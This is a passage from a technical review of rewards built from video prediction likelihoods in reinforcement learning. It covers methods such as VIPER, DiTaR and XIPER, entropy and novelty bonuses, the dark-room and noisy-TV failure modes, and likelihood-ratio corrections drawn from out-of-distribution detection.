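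In *TeViR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the task reward on eight MetaWorld tasks. Within two million steps, agents trained with VIPER or Diffusion Reward failed most of them. On a door-closing task, Diffusion Reward agents learned to close the door and then lost the skill. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy reward being unstable without the task reward. Another possible explanation is that the novelty bonus for closing the door shrinks as it becomes familiar, leaving the agent to pursue whatever observations are most likely under the video model.

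Their own method did better in these tests. It generates an eight-frame video of the whole task from a written instruction, then rewards the robot when its view resembles one of the frames it has reached so far. A motionless robot would score well on resemblance alone because its view matches the first frame. The method therefore adds 0.125 for each frame of progress through the video, plus 1 for matching the last frame, so the robot gets more reward for advancing than for staying at the start.

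### Results from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) extend VIPER to videos of experts that look different from the agent. Their method, XIPER, uses a translation network to make the agent's frames look like the expert's, then scores them with a video model. They tested it on eight Control tasks where the expert is orange and the agent grey, and on three where the agent has a thicker body.

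XIPER outperformed VIPER and two adversarial methods on most of these tasks. A figure caption puts the count at nine out of twelve, but the paper lists only eleven tasks, so the exact number is uncertain. VIPER without translation performed reasonably well when the colour changed, but its performance dropped sharply when the body was thicker. The results are averages over three runs.

These tasks are a weak test of whether the reward makes agents stay still. In seven of the eleven, the agent has to reach a position and hold it, for example by balancing a pole or keeping a ball in a cup. The camera image is almost static when the agent succeeds, so a preference for predictable frames may help. The other four require the agent to keep walking or running. When Yang and colleagues removed the exploration bonus, performance improved on some tasks but fell substantially on one of the running tasks.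 The drop is what one would expect if the likelihood term favours stillness, though they don't report whether the agent stopped moving.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable comparison in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They retrained VIPER and Diffusion Reward on expert videos and tested them against their own method, DiTaR, and ReWiND, which estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. All the agents also received the task reward and a novelty bonus. The table gives the success rate at the end of training.

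| Learned reward | MetaWorld (12 tasks) | ManiSkill (4 robot-arm tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Agents trained with VIPER or Diffusion Reward were less successful than agents trained without a learned reward. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Huang and colleagues reported, especially since Li and colleagues used the same training setup and gave the learned reward a weight of 0.05 on ten of the twelve MetaWorld tasks. The two studies used different sets of tasks, and Li and colleagues had less reason to tune the competing methods than their own. Even with a small weight, the learned reward can keep the agent from ever succeeding, because the agent receives it at every step, while the task reward is zero until the agent succeeds.

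Li and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on stillness. They took 16 expert videos from Bridge, a public collection of robot recordings, and 16 from their own robot. They then altered the sequence of frames without changing the frames themselves, for example by duplicating frames to create pauses. Each cell in the table gives the change in reward for Bridge first, then for their own robot.

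| Change to the video | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated frames | +7.0% / +5.3% | +0.9% / +6.8% | −21.1% / −26.4% |
| Looped segment | −1.7% / +0.7% | −0.6% / +7.4% | −3.5% / −1.0% |
| Backward drift | −0.5% / +0.6% | −1.1% / +7.0% | −2.4% / −1.6% |
| Shuffled chunks | −6.0% / −11.8% | −0.7% / −2.5% | −16.8% / −9.2% |

VIPER's reward rose when the researchers inserted pauses into the video and fell when they shuffled it, because shuffled frames jump from one moment to another. Diffusion Reward also gave higher rewards for pauses and, on the second set of videos, for loops and backward movement. The signs of these changes are more informative than their sizes, because adding a constant to a reward changes the percentages without changing which behaviour it favours. The test covers expert videos with added pauses, which is a less extreme case than a robot that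 never moves.

The same rewards were sensitive to changes unrelated to the task. On MetaWorld videos, heavy changes in lighting altered VIPER's average reward by 49.7%, while shuffling nearby frames altered it by about 10%. An agent trained on these rewards may therefore gain more reward from the scene's appearance than from its own actions.

DiTaR differs in two main ways. It scores a compressed description of the video, which its training procedure tries to limit to changes relevant to the task. It also rewards improvement in the score instead of the score itself. If φ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the latest frames fit the task, the reward is

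r = φ(now) − φ(four steps ago)

A motionless robot with a constant score earns nothing from this, however high the score. Suppose the robot has a score of 1 throughout an episode of 250 steps. Paying out φ would give it 250 in total, while paying out the difference gives it zero. Going back and forth doesn't help either, because each rise in the score is followed by an equal fall. (Li and colleagues also rescale the reward, which adds a constant to every step, but their episodes all have the same length.)

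When φ itself was the reward, agents learned several tasks more slowly, including pulling a coffee mug and opening a tap, but learned to turn a dial about equally well. Another test used each reward to label 150 recordings of a real robot and trained policies from those recordings without further practice. DiTaR's policies succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for ReWiND, 8 for Diffusion Reward and 5 for VIPER.

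Over a whole episode, the terms of the difference reward mostly cancel, leaving only the first four and last four scores, so the total can't exceed 4 before rescaling, whatever the robot does in between. The reward can help a robot learn faster, but its total is a poor measure of which of two complete attempts is better. In simulation, DiTaR still relies on the task reward to signal success.

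## Entropy and exploration bonuses

Where no task reward signals success, an engineer can counter the pull of predictable frames by paying the agent for varied ones. The average likelihood reward is −H(q) − KL(q‖p), so it penalises variety by exactly the entropy of the agent's observations. A bonus of the same size cancels that penalty:

E_q[ln p] + H(q) = −KL(q‖p)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero when q equals p, so the agent should now match the model's distribution instead of seeking its mode. In the coin example, an agent that always produces heads still earns −0.511 nats per toss, because its tosses have no entropy and so add no bonus. An agent that produces heads 60% of the time earns −0.673 plus a bonus of 0.673, for a total of zero.

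Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the likelihood alone an evidence objective and the likelihood plus entropy a divergence objective. They compared the two by fitting a distribution to a target with two humps, a broad one centred on 1 and a narrower one centred on 4. The evidence objective shrank the fit to an extremely sharp spike at the target's mode, while the divergence objective reproduced both humps almost exactly. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) draws the same contrast and warns that minimising surprise can have trivial solutions.

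The entropy term also brings in the curiosity that ln p lacks. If observations depend on a hidden state of the world, their entropy has two parts:

entropy of observations = noise + information

Noise is the entropy the observations would still have if the state were known, and information is how much they reveal about the state on average. An agent with the full bonus therefore gains from learning about its surroundings, as Millidge and colleagues argue. But it gains just as much from a nat of noise as from a nat of information.

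### Smaller weights and KL penalties

Suppose the engineer gives the entropy bonus a weight α, so that the agent maximises E_q[ln p] + α H(q). Dividing by α doesn't change which q is best, and it gives

E_q[ln p^(1/α)] + H(q)

This has the same form as the full bonus, with p^(1/α) in place of p. If the agent can bring about any distribution, the best one is therefore

q ∝ p^(1/α)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the formula gives these results:

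| Weight α | Power 1/α | Agent's share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98% |
| 0 (no bonus) | – | 100% |

A weight below 1 sharpens the distribution towards the mode, and a weight above 1 flattens it.

Engineers who train language models often use a KL penalty where others would use an entropy bonus. If the reward is ln p and the penalty, with weight β, is for departing from the same model p, the objective is

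E_q[ln p] − β KL(q‖p) = (1 + β) E_q[ln p] + β H(q)

The penalty adds entropy with weight β, but it also adds more likelihood with the same weight. Relative to the likelihood, the entropy has a weight of β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. The best distribution is

q ∝ p^(1+1/β)

Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove this result for language models in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. The power exceeds 1 for any finite β, so a KL penalty can slow the drift towards the mode and keep the result near p, but it cannot restore p exactly. The coin lands heads 61% of the time when β is 10, 69% when β is 1, and 99% when β is 0.1. When β is 0.005, a value from the language-model studies described earlier, the power is 201 and tails almost never appears.

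Some researchers want this sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes it as a way to draw out a model's existing knowledge, on the grounds that a model's most probable responses are often its best. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance between the true reward and the log-likelihood, measured under the sharpened distribution. In the earlier example of a problem with 100 correct derivations and one popular wrong guess, this covariance is positive at first but negative by the time the sharpening exponent reaches 2. Once it is negative, more sharpening lowers accuracy.

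### The two rooms with a bonus

Sharpening is riskier for an agent that acts over many steps, as the example of the workbench and the unlit store room shows. A step of work has a log-likelihood of −2.089 nats and, with eight equally likely frames, an entropy of 2.079 nats. With the full bonus, each step of work therefore has a net reward of −0.010 nats. Entering the dark room still carries a one-time penalty of 4.605 nats, since black frames have no entropy and earn no bonus. Never entering is now better than entering at once in episodes of up to 458 steps, compared with two steps without the bonus.

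Reducing the weight slightly removes most of this protection. The table's third column compares an agent that always works with one that enters immediately. The last column gives the best policy's chance of entering at each step early in a long episode.

| Weight α | Cost of a step of work | Longest episode in which working wins | Chance of entering per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.089 | 2 steps | 100% |
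| 0.5 | 1.050 | 4 steps | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.218 | 21 steps | 22% |
| 1 | 0.010 | 458 steps | 1% |

The 88% comes from squaring the probability of every sequence. Each further step of work then multiplies the total weight of the sequences that stay at the bench by 8 × (0.99/8)², or about 0.12, while each further step in the dark room multiplies the dark sequence's weight by 1. Squaring shrinks the many working sequences far more than the single dark sequence because each of them has a low probability.

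Sharpening one step at a time has the opposite effect. If the engineer squares only the probabilities for the next frame and rescales them, the chance of entering falls from 1% to 0.08%, because entering is an improbable next step. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that, compared with sharpening each token separately, sharpening whole sequences favours tokens whose continuations are more predictable. Lowering a language model's temperature therefore doesn't reliably show what training on its likelihood will do, because the training also favours tokens that make the rest of the sequence easier to predict.

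Even the full bonus doesn't keep the agent out of the dark room. The best behaviour in this example is to copy the model exactly, which scores zero, more than always working or entering at once. The agent then enters with probability 1% at each step, which gives it a 63% chance of ending up in the dark over a hundred steps. That is right if the experts go there that often, but if they never do, the 1% is an error in the model and the agent copies it.

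Millidge and colleagues relate matching to a habit that psychologists have observed in people. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time, although they would get more reward by always choosing the first. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this habit may be worth the lost reward in a changing world, because it keeps people informed about both options. A robot trained to match its recordings similarly does worse when it copies the experts' mistakes, and it gains little in return if the engineer only wants the task done.

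### Bonuses in practice

To compute the exact bonus, an engineer needs to know how probable the agent's observations are under its current policy. One way to estimate this is to train a second density model on those observations, which makes the reward a likelihood ratio, but most engineers use something simpler.

An action-entropy bonus rewards the policy for choosing its actions at random. Millidge and colleagues point out that this produces only undirected exploration, which is too slow in large environments where rewards are rare. The bonus may also fail to keep an agent out of the dark room. Suppose an agent at the bench has eight equally likely movements, and each produces a different frame. Its action entropy is 2.079 nats a step, the same as the entropy of its observations, so the bonus offsets the average penalty for varied observations. But the agent can earn the same bonus by waving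 its arms in eight different ways in the store room, where the camera records only black. The dark room therefore becomes the better choice almost as early as it did without the bonus.

Random network distillation (RND) gives agents a bonus for novel observations. It passes each observation through a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict the output. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which shrinks as observations become familiar. Plan2Explore trains several models to predict what follows from the agent's actions and adds a bonus where they disagree. Escontrela and colleagues used both methods in VIPER. They paired RND with DrQ, an algorithm that learns directly from experience, and Plan2Explore, using ten models, with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated by that model.

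Their derivation doesn't call for the RND or Plan2Explore bonus. It uses the entropy of the next frame at each step, given the frames so far and the current policy. The two bonuses depend instead on everything the agent has seen since training began. An agent that follows a fixed route through a large, predictable building earns a large novelty bonus on its first trip, although its observations have no entropy. An agent that keeps varying its movements at a familiar workbench has high-entropy observations but soon earns almost no novelty bonus.

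| Bonus | Waving in the dark room | Varied work at a familiar bench | Static that never repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation entropy | None | Lasting | Lasting |
| Action entropy | Lasting | Lasting | Lasting, if actions stay random |
| RND applied to images | Fades | Fades | Can last |
| Disagreement among models | Fades | Fades | Fades, often slowly |

The penalty for work stays the same as a novelty bonus fades. In the two-room example, the bonus must be about 2.09 nats a step to cancel that penalty. If it falls to 2 nats, entering the dark room becomes better in episodes longer than 51 steps, and at 1 nat, in episodes longer than four steps. An agent may therefore stay at the bench early in training and move to the dark room later, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

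The bonuses also differ in their units. Entropy and log-likelihood are both in nats, so a weight of 1 on entropy has a definite meaning. The size of the RND bonus depends on the scale of a random network, and the size of the disagreement bonus depends on how the engineer scales the predictions. A weight of 1 on either of these could correspond to almost any α, and the equivalent α shrinks as the bonus fades.

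### With and without the bonus

Escontrela and colleagues tested the disagreement bonus on DeepMind Control tasks. Without an exploration bonus, VIPER collapsed, as noted in the previous section. Performance improved as they increased the weight of the bonus, up to an equal weighting with the likelihood.

This fits the derivation, but there is another possible explanation. Escontrela and colleagues also wanted the bonus because an agent with a reward at every step may settle early on mediocre behaviour and never find anything better. In that case the likelihood reward could favour the expert's behaviour, and the agent would only need help finding it. The bonus could then fade without harm, since the agent needs it only at the beginning. The ablation can't separate the two explanations, because removing the bonus changes both what the reward favours and how widely the agent searches. An engineer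 could separate them by taking a policy that already behaves like the expert and training it without the bonus. If the policy abandons the task, the likelihood reward favours something other than the expert's behaviour.

Removing the same kind of bonus from XIPER improved performance on some tasks but badly hurt it on others, such as the running task Cheetah-run. Yang and colleagues got the most consistent results with a bonus weight of 1.

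These mixed results suggest that whether the bonus helps or harms depends on the task. When an agent succeeds by holding still, as in balancing a pole, a novelty bonus works against it by encouraging movement. The bonus helps a runner, which fails if it stops. This explanation is tentative because Yang and colleagues compared only three tasks. Still, an average over many tasks, like the one Escontrela and colleagues give, can hide tasks where the bonus does harm.

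### Attraction to noise

A bonus that doesn't fade can draw the agent towards anything unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a curious agent that finds a television showing static and watches it forever. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain it as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty, both of which a bonus for prediction error rewards. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it shrinks as the agent learns. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, which no amount of data removes.

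With the exact entropy bonus at a weight of 1, noise can never give a positive net reward on average, because the average surprisal of any set of observations is at least as large as their entropy. At higher weights, it can. Suppose the store room contains a television that shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures at each step, and the model has learned this. Each step of watching has an average log-likelihood of −6.91 nats and an entropy of 6.91 nats. These cancel at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 1.5, watching earns 3.45 nats a step and working earns only 1.03. An engineer who doubles the bonus to get an agent out of a dark room may therefore send it to the television. With RND or disagreement, the engineer can't tell in advance which weight is too high.

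*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a grid of rooms, one of which contained a noisy television. An agent trained with RND spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained with SGCRL, a method for reaching a goal. The RND agent looked like the better explorer because it visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the SGCRL agent, but the television had created many of those states. Task success was a poor indicator of the distraction, since adding the television lowered it by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the SGCRL agent.

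Noise is harder to avoid when the agent can produce it. *CIG* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds where the floor around the agent changes to new random colours whenever the agent uses the "drop" action. The agent decides when the colours change but can't predict what they will be, so every use of the action earns a bonus for prediction error. A robot could produce similar noise by shaking its camera or scattering a pile of screws.

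The bonus's input also matters. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests two versions of RND, one that receives the agent's position and one that receives the picture in its cell, on a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells show unlearnable random pictures. Positions repeat, so the position-based bonus fades in both halves of the grid, while the random pictures can keep looking new. An engineer who can measure a robot's joint angles or the positions of objects can therefore avoid some of the noise by computing novelty from those measurements instead of from the image.

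Hou and colleagues propose rewarding learning progress. Their agent has a model that predicts the next observation and a second network that estimates how large the model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the logarithm of the estimated old error minus the logarithm of the current error, so it is positive when the model has improved. Static is as unpredictable after an update as before it, so the bonus for watching it is about zero. Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They report that their agents explored more of a noisy three-dimensional maze than agents with competing bonuses, and scored higher in noisy Atari games.

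Adding a learning-progress bonus to a likelihood reward keeps the agent away from the television, but not permanently out of the dark room. Once the agent has learned all it can about its bench, the bonus falls to zero and the likelihood reward again favors the dark room. A bonus for disagreement among models has the same weakness. An observation-entropy bonus avoids it by continuing to reward variety that the agent already understands, but then only the likelihood term keeps the agent away from the television.

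### Setting two policies against each other

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* tries to avoid both the dark room and the noisy television by alternating two policies, Explore and Control, in one agent. As in SMiRL, Control's reward is the log-likelihood of its observations under a simple model refitted during each episode. Explore's reward is the negative of Control's reward on the next turn, so Explore is rewarded for leaving the agent where Control will have difficulty making observations predictable. Only the second half of Control's turn counts towards the reward, so Control can accept surprising observations in the first half if they lead to more predictable ones later.

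The theory behind the method assumes that each observation reveals which state the agent is in, although one state can produce many observations. The entropy of the observations then splits into

H(o) = average of H(o|s) + H(s)

The emission entropy, H(o|s), measures how varied the observations from a state s are, and H(s) measures how varied the agent's visited states are. These are the noise and information terms from earlier. Dark rooms, as formally defined in the first section, are the states with the lowest emission entropy, and an agent that minimises H(o) stays in one permanently.

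An agent that maximises H(o) and can move freely between states spends time in each state in proportion to e^h, where h is that state's emission entropy. If three rooms each show one fixed picture and a fourth shows a hundred equally likely ones, the agent spends 100/103 of its time, or about 97%, in the fourth.

In the game, Control retreats to a dark room at the end of each turn. All dark rooms have the same emission entropy, so Explore can't gain by adding noise and can only vary which dark room Control ends up in. If the agent can always get from any state to some dark room in exactly T steps, and back in no more than T, the game provably takes it to within T steps of every state. The agent still ends up in dark rooms, but it has to move between them. The guarantee is weak where one dark room is close to every state, because visiting that room alone satisfies it.

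In tests on grids of four rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights, the two-policy agent visited every room during training. The RND agent was slower and became distracted by the lights. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. When the grid had a switch that stopped the lights, the SMiRL and two-policy agents learned to press it, but the RND agent never did.

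The contest also produced behaviour in stages. In a grid with a noisy room and a dark one, Control first learned to walk to the dark room. Explore responded by returning to the noisy room and moving as far from the door as it could, so that Control ran out of time. Control then learned to lock the door from inside the dark room.

The researchers also trained agents on four Atari games without the game's reward and then measured their scores. The two-policy agent did best in three of the games, and SMiRL did best in Freeway, where avoiding surprise is almost the same as avoiding cars. RND's scores often fell during training as its bonus faded. The plots show only the best three of six runs for each method, so they give little evidence of how reliably any of them works.

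According to *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, this kind of contest is prone to unstable training. The paper instead uses a single policy that either minimises or maximises surprise for a whole episode. A simple trial-and-error rule chooses between the two, favouring whichever moves the entropy of the agent's observations further, in either direction, from that of an agent acting at random.

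In a static maze, an agent that only minimised surprise stood still, while the adaptive agent and an agent that only maximised surprise consistently found the goal. When the task was to catch randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimiser caught them, which made the scene more predictable, while the surprise-maximiser avoided them. On a small butterfly map, the two objectives changed the entropy by about the same amount, which gave the adaptive agent's rule little basis for choosing between them.

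Both methods work without expert recordings, so neither can fix a frozen likelihood reward without changes. An engineer could reward Control with the frozen model's ln p, and Explore would then keep moving the agent away from wherever it settled. The proof of coverage would no longer apply, because it assumes a model fitted to the agent's own observations. Explore would also earn the most reward by leaving the agent in situations that the experts never faced, where the frozen model's scores are least reliable.

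## Likelihood ratios and other reference scores

A frozen model's scores for unfamiliar situations can be too high when those situations are simple. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained image models on one collection of pictures and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to simpler pictures from another collection than to pictures from the first. One remedy is to subtract a reference score from the model's score. The reference score measures how predictable an input is regardless of the task.

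### Plain pictures score highest

Most of their experiments used Glow, a model that can compute an image's log-likelihood exactly because it uses reversible steps to turn the image into a point in a bell-shaped distribution. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and also used it to score photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Each image has 3,072 colour values. The last column converts the reported averages to nats per image.

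| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Surprisal, bits per colour value | Surprisal per image, nats |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 | 7,210 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen images | 3.464 | 7,376 |
| House numbers | 2.389 | 5,087 |
| A single uniform colour | 0.589 | 1,254 |

The average house-number image scores about 2,290 nats higher than the average unseen CIFAR-10 image, and an image of a uniform colour scores about 6,120 nats higher. If this model's score were used as a reward without context frames, an agent would receive thousands of extra nats per step for pointing its camera at a plain surface.

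The same thing happened with other image collections and other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as VIPER's transformer predicts codes. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images, so the danger is greatest when the expert recordings are visually busy and the agent can find plainer scenes.

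Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to contrast. The two collections have roughly the same average colours, but the colour values of the house numbers vary 11% to 21% less, depending on the colour channel. For a simplified version of Glow, they use an approximation to show that the collection with less variance should score higher whatever the model's weights. They then raised the likelihood of both collections by fading the images towards grey. A robot rewarded for likely observations could similarly raise its reward by dimming the lights.

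### Are the densities right or wrong?

One explanation is that the model's densities may be correct, but typical images don't have the highest density. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), develops this explanation. Suppose a model describes each of the 3,072 colour values with an independent bell curve centred on mid-grey. An all-grey image has the highest density, about 1,536 nats above a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations from that image, so they almost never look grey. Similarly, in the coin example, all heads was the most probable sequence but almost never occurred.

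Nalisnick and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 model never generated anything resembling a house number, although it scored house numbers highly. Similarly, a model of clothing pictures scored an all-black image higher than any other input they tried, but never generated one.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue for the other explanation, that the model has estimated the densities badly, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The typicality explanation requires house numbers to have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. But if CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles never look like house numbers, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and the high scores must be errors.

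*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates how such errors arise when a model is too simple for its data. If the data form two clusters, around −1 and +1, and the model is a single bell curve, the best fit is centred on zero, so the model gives its highest density to a value that hardly ever occurs. Engineers usually choose between models by their scores on held-out data from the same source, and these scores don't measure the densities that the models give to other kinds of data.

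The absence of house numbers from the samples doesn't settle the dispute, because a region can have a high density and still be too small for a sample to land in it, whether or not the density is right. Some models of another type, energy-based models, do give unfamiliar images lower likelihoods, but experiments in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) suggest that their densities for such images can be inaccurate. A model can therefore rank images sensibly even when its densities are wrong. The paper concludes that a failed likelihood test is not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model.

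The dispute matters to a reward designer mainly because it determines whether a better model would help. A better model would remove estimation errors, but it would not stop the agent from preferring the dark room in the two-room example, where the model was already perfect.

### Rewarding typical scores

If typical inputs have middling surprisal, an engineer can treat very low surprisal as a warning sign. Nalisnick and colleagues test a batch of inputs by averaging its surprisal under the model and measuring how far that average is above or below the model's entropy. They estimate the entropy from the average surprisal of the training data, which worked better than using the model's own samples. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out data and measuring how far the batch averages usually are from the estimated entropy.

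The test caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* found that even elaborate tests based on log-likelihood were ineffective.

Later work measures typicality in other ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines a penalty for atypical inputs with a measure of how well a model reconstructs them. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a score based on how steeply the log-likelihood changes as the image changes. In the bell-curve example, this slope is zero at the grey image and much larger for typical samples. The score does well on various benchmarks, despite criticism of the theory behind it.

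All of these methods were designed to detect strange inputs, and turning one into a reward takes some care. A reward that compares each frame's surprisal with the entropy expected at that step leaves the dark room as attractive as before. In the two-room example, the next frame at the bench has an entropy of 2.115 nats and a frame of work has a surprisal of 2.089, a difference of 0.026. In the dark room, both values are zero, so a dark frame is perfectly typical after another dark frame.

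A fixed target of 2.089 nats a step would work better here, because every later dark frame would miss it by 2.089. But real tasks contain easy and hard moments, and a fixed target would penalise experts for both. If the engineer applies the target to the average over many steps, the agent could reach it by spending about 30% of its time watching the television with random pictures, at 6.91 nats a step, and the rest facing a wall.

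### Subtracting a background or a file size

A likelihood ratio compares two models' scores for the same input:

score = ln p(input) − ln b(input)

Here p is the task model and b is the reference model. If an input is easy for any model to predict, both terms are high and largely cancel.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren and colleagues train the reference model on perturbed copies of the training data. The perturbations damage the content that matters but leave much of the background intact, so the reference model learns mainly the background. Subtracting its score from the task model's score leaves a measure of what the task model has learned beyond the background.

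*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary image compressor as the reference. A compressor that stores an image in L bits has in effect given it a probability of 2^−L, so correcting for file size also amounts to taking a likelihood ratio. In the table below, the model's surprisals are the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, but the compressed sizes are invented.

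| Image | Model's surprisal | Compressed size, in nats | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen CIFAR-10 image | 7,376 | 9,000 | +1,624 |
| House number | 5,087 | 5,500 | +413 |
| Uniform colour | 1,254 | 100 | −1,154 |

The correction reverses the order. The uniform image does worst because the compressor stores it even more cheaply than the model predicts it.

Neither reference works for every kind of unfamiliar input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter. In a ratio, choosing the reference means making that assumption. For example, someone who subtracts file size assumes that the troublesome inputs are simple.

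### The agent's own behaviour as the reference

In *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021), Jaegle and colleagues bring the ratio into control. They train one model on the expert's observations and another on the agent's own, and reward the agent with

r = ln p(next | past) − ln q̂(next | past)

where q̂ is the model of the agent's own transitions, which they keep updating as the agent learns. The method needs no record of the expert's actions. On the DeepMind Control tasks, it performed about as well as a strong adversarial imitation method, and it did better when the observations included features that had nothing to do with the task.

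With this reference, the ratio and the entropy bonus are the same repair. If q̂ matches the agent's true distribution q, the average of −ln q̂ is the entropy H(q), so the average reward is −KL(q‖p), as in the previous section. If q̂ is inaccurate, the average reward becomes

E_q[ln p − ln q̂] = −KL(q‖p) + KL(q‖q̂)

The last term rewards the agent for behavior that its own model doesn't yet predict well. If the agent starts doing something to which q̂ assigns a probability of 1%, it gets an extra 4.6 nats each time until the engineer updates q̂. Slow updates therefore add a kind of novelty bonus, which fades as the model improves.

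A fixed reference b works differently. The average reward is then

E_q[ln p − ln b] = KL(q‖b) − KL(q‖p)

so the agent gains by moving away from the reference as well as by moving towards the experts. Because b doesn't depend on q, this reward is again an average of fixed scores, so an agent that can bring about any sequence does best to repeat the one with the highest ratio. The engineer has to check that this new target is a good one.

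### A third room

In the two-room example, suppose a fixed reference model was trained on many kinds of places and has little information about this workshop. It assigns each frame of work a probability of 1/64, while the task model assigns 0.99/8. The agent therefore earns −2.09 + 4.16 = +2.07 nats per step of work. Both models assign probability 1 to a dark frame following another dark frame, so the agent earns zero for each dark frame after the first.

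If the reference also gives the first dark frame a probability of 1/64, entering the dark room lowers the agent's score by 0.45 nats. Over a hundred steps, the agent at the bench scores about 207 nats, and the agent in the dark room scores −0.45. Working gives the higher total from the first step, regardless of the episode's length.

The television is now in a third room, the noise room. The task model still gives each picture a probability of 1/1,000, but the reference model hasn't learned the pictures and gives each 1/1,000,000. Watching the screen earns −6.91 + 13.82 = +6.91 nats a step, more than three times the reward for work. Even if the agent loses 10 nats getting into the noise room, it is ahead of the worker by the fourth step.

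The table compares this reference with the agent's own transitions, assuming the second model has fully learned the agent's behaviour. Each figure is the reward for one more step of the same activity.

| Reference | Varied work | The same work frame repeated | Dark room | Noise room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.09 | −2.09 | 0 | −6.91 |
| Fixed general model | +2.07 | +2.07 | 0 | +6.91 |
| Agent's own transitions | −0.01 | −2.09 | 0 | 0 |

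The fixed reference favours the bench over the dark room most clearly, but it rewards noise and doesn't distinguish varied work from repetitive work. Using the agent's own transitions as the reference removes the attraction of noise and penalises repetition. However, it leaves the agent nearly indifferent between the bench and the dark room once it is in the dark room, so only the penalty for entering keeps it out, for up to the 458 steps calculated earlier.

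The noise room is attractive because the task model predicts it better than the reference does. The same can happen with details unrelated to the task. If all the recordings come from one laboratory, the task model may also have learned how a faulty lamp flickers there, and the agent would be rewarded for watching the lamp. An engineer can reduce this risk by training the reference on footage of the same rooms with nobody doing the task. The reference would then learn the random pictures too, and the reward for watching them would fall to about zero. But if that footage includes some of the task, the reference will also learn to predict the task, and the reward for doing it will shrink.

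Ratios can also be positive, which gives an agent that controls the length of the episode a reason to put off finishing.

### Choosing the most predictable video

In 2026, researchers used related scores to make generated videos more physically plausible, either by selecting among videos or by training the models that generate them. The results show whether the scores favour stillness and how well a reference corrects for it, but not what an agent choosing its own actions would do.

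*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores generated videos with a measure called WMReward. It uses V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts a numerical description of upcoming frames instead of the frames themselves. The model takes 8 frames of a generated video and predicts the description of the next 8. WMReward is the similarity between that prediction and the description of the frames the generator produced, averaged over the video. (The printed formula is one minus the similarity, which would reward disagreement, but the text makes clear that the score is meant to reward agreement.) The score rises when the future is easy to predict, as a likelihood does, although it isn't a likelihood.

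The simplest way to use the reward is to generate several videos and keep the one with the highest reward. On PhysicsIQ, which compares a generated continuation with film of the real event, choosing from 16 videos this way raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 42.3 to 46.4. For MAGI-1, which continued a three-second clip, the score rose from 55.2 to 60.3, and to 62.0 when Yuan and colleagues also used the reward to steer the generator. These gains make it unlikely that the method simply picks still videos, because part of the PhysicsIQ score depends on movement in the right places at the right times.

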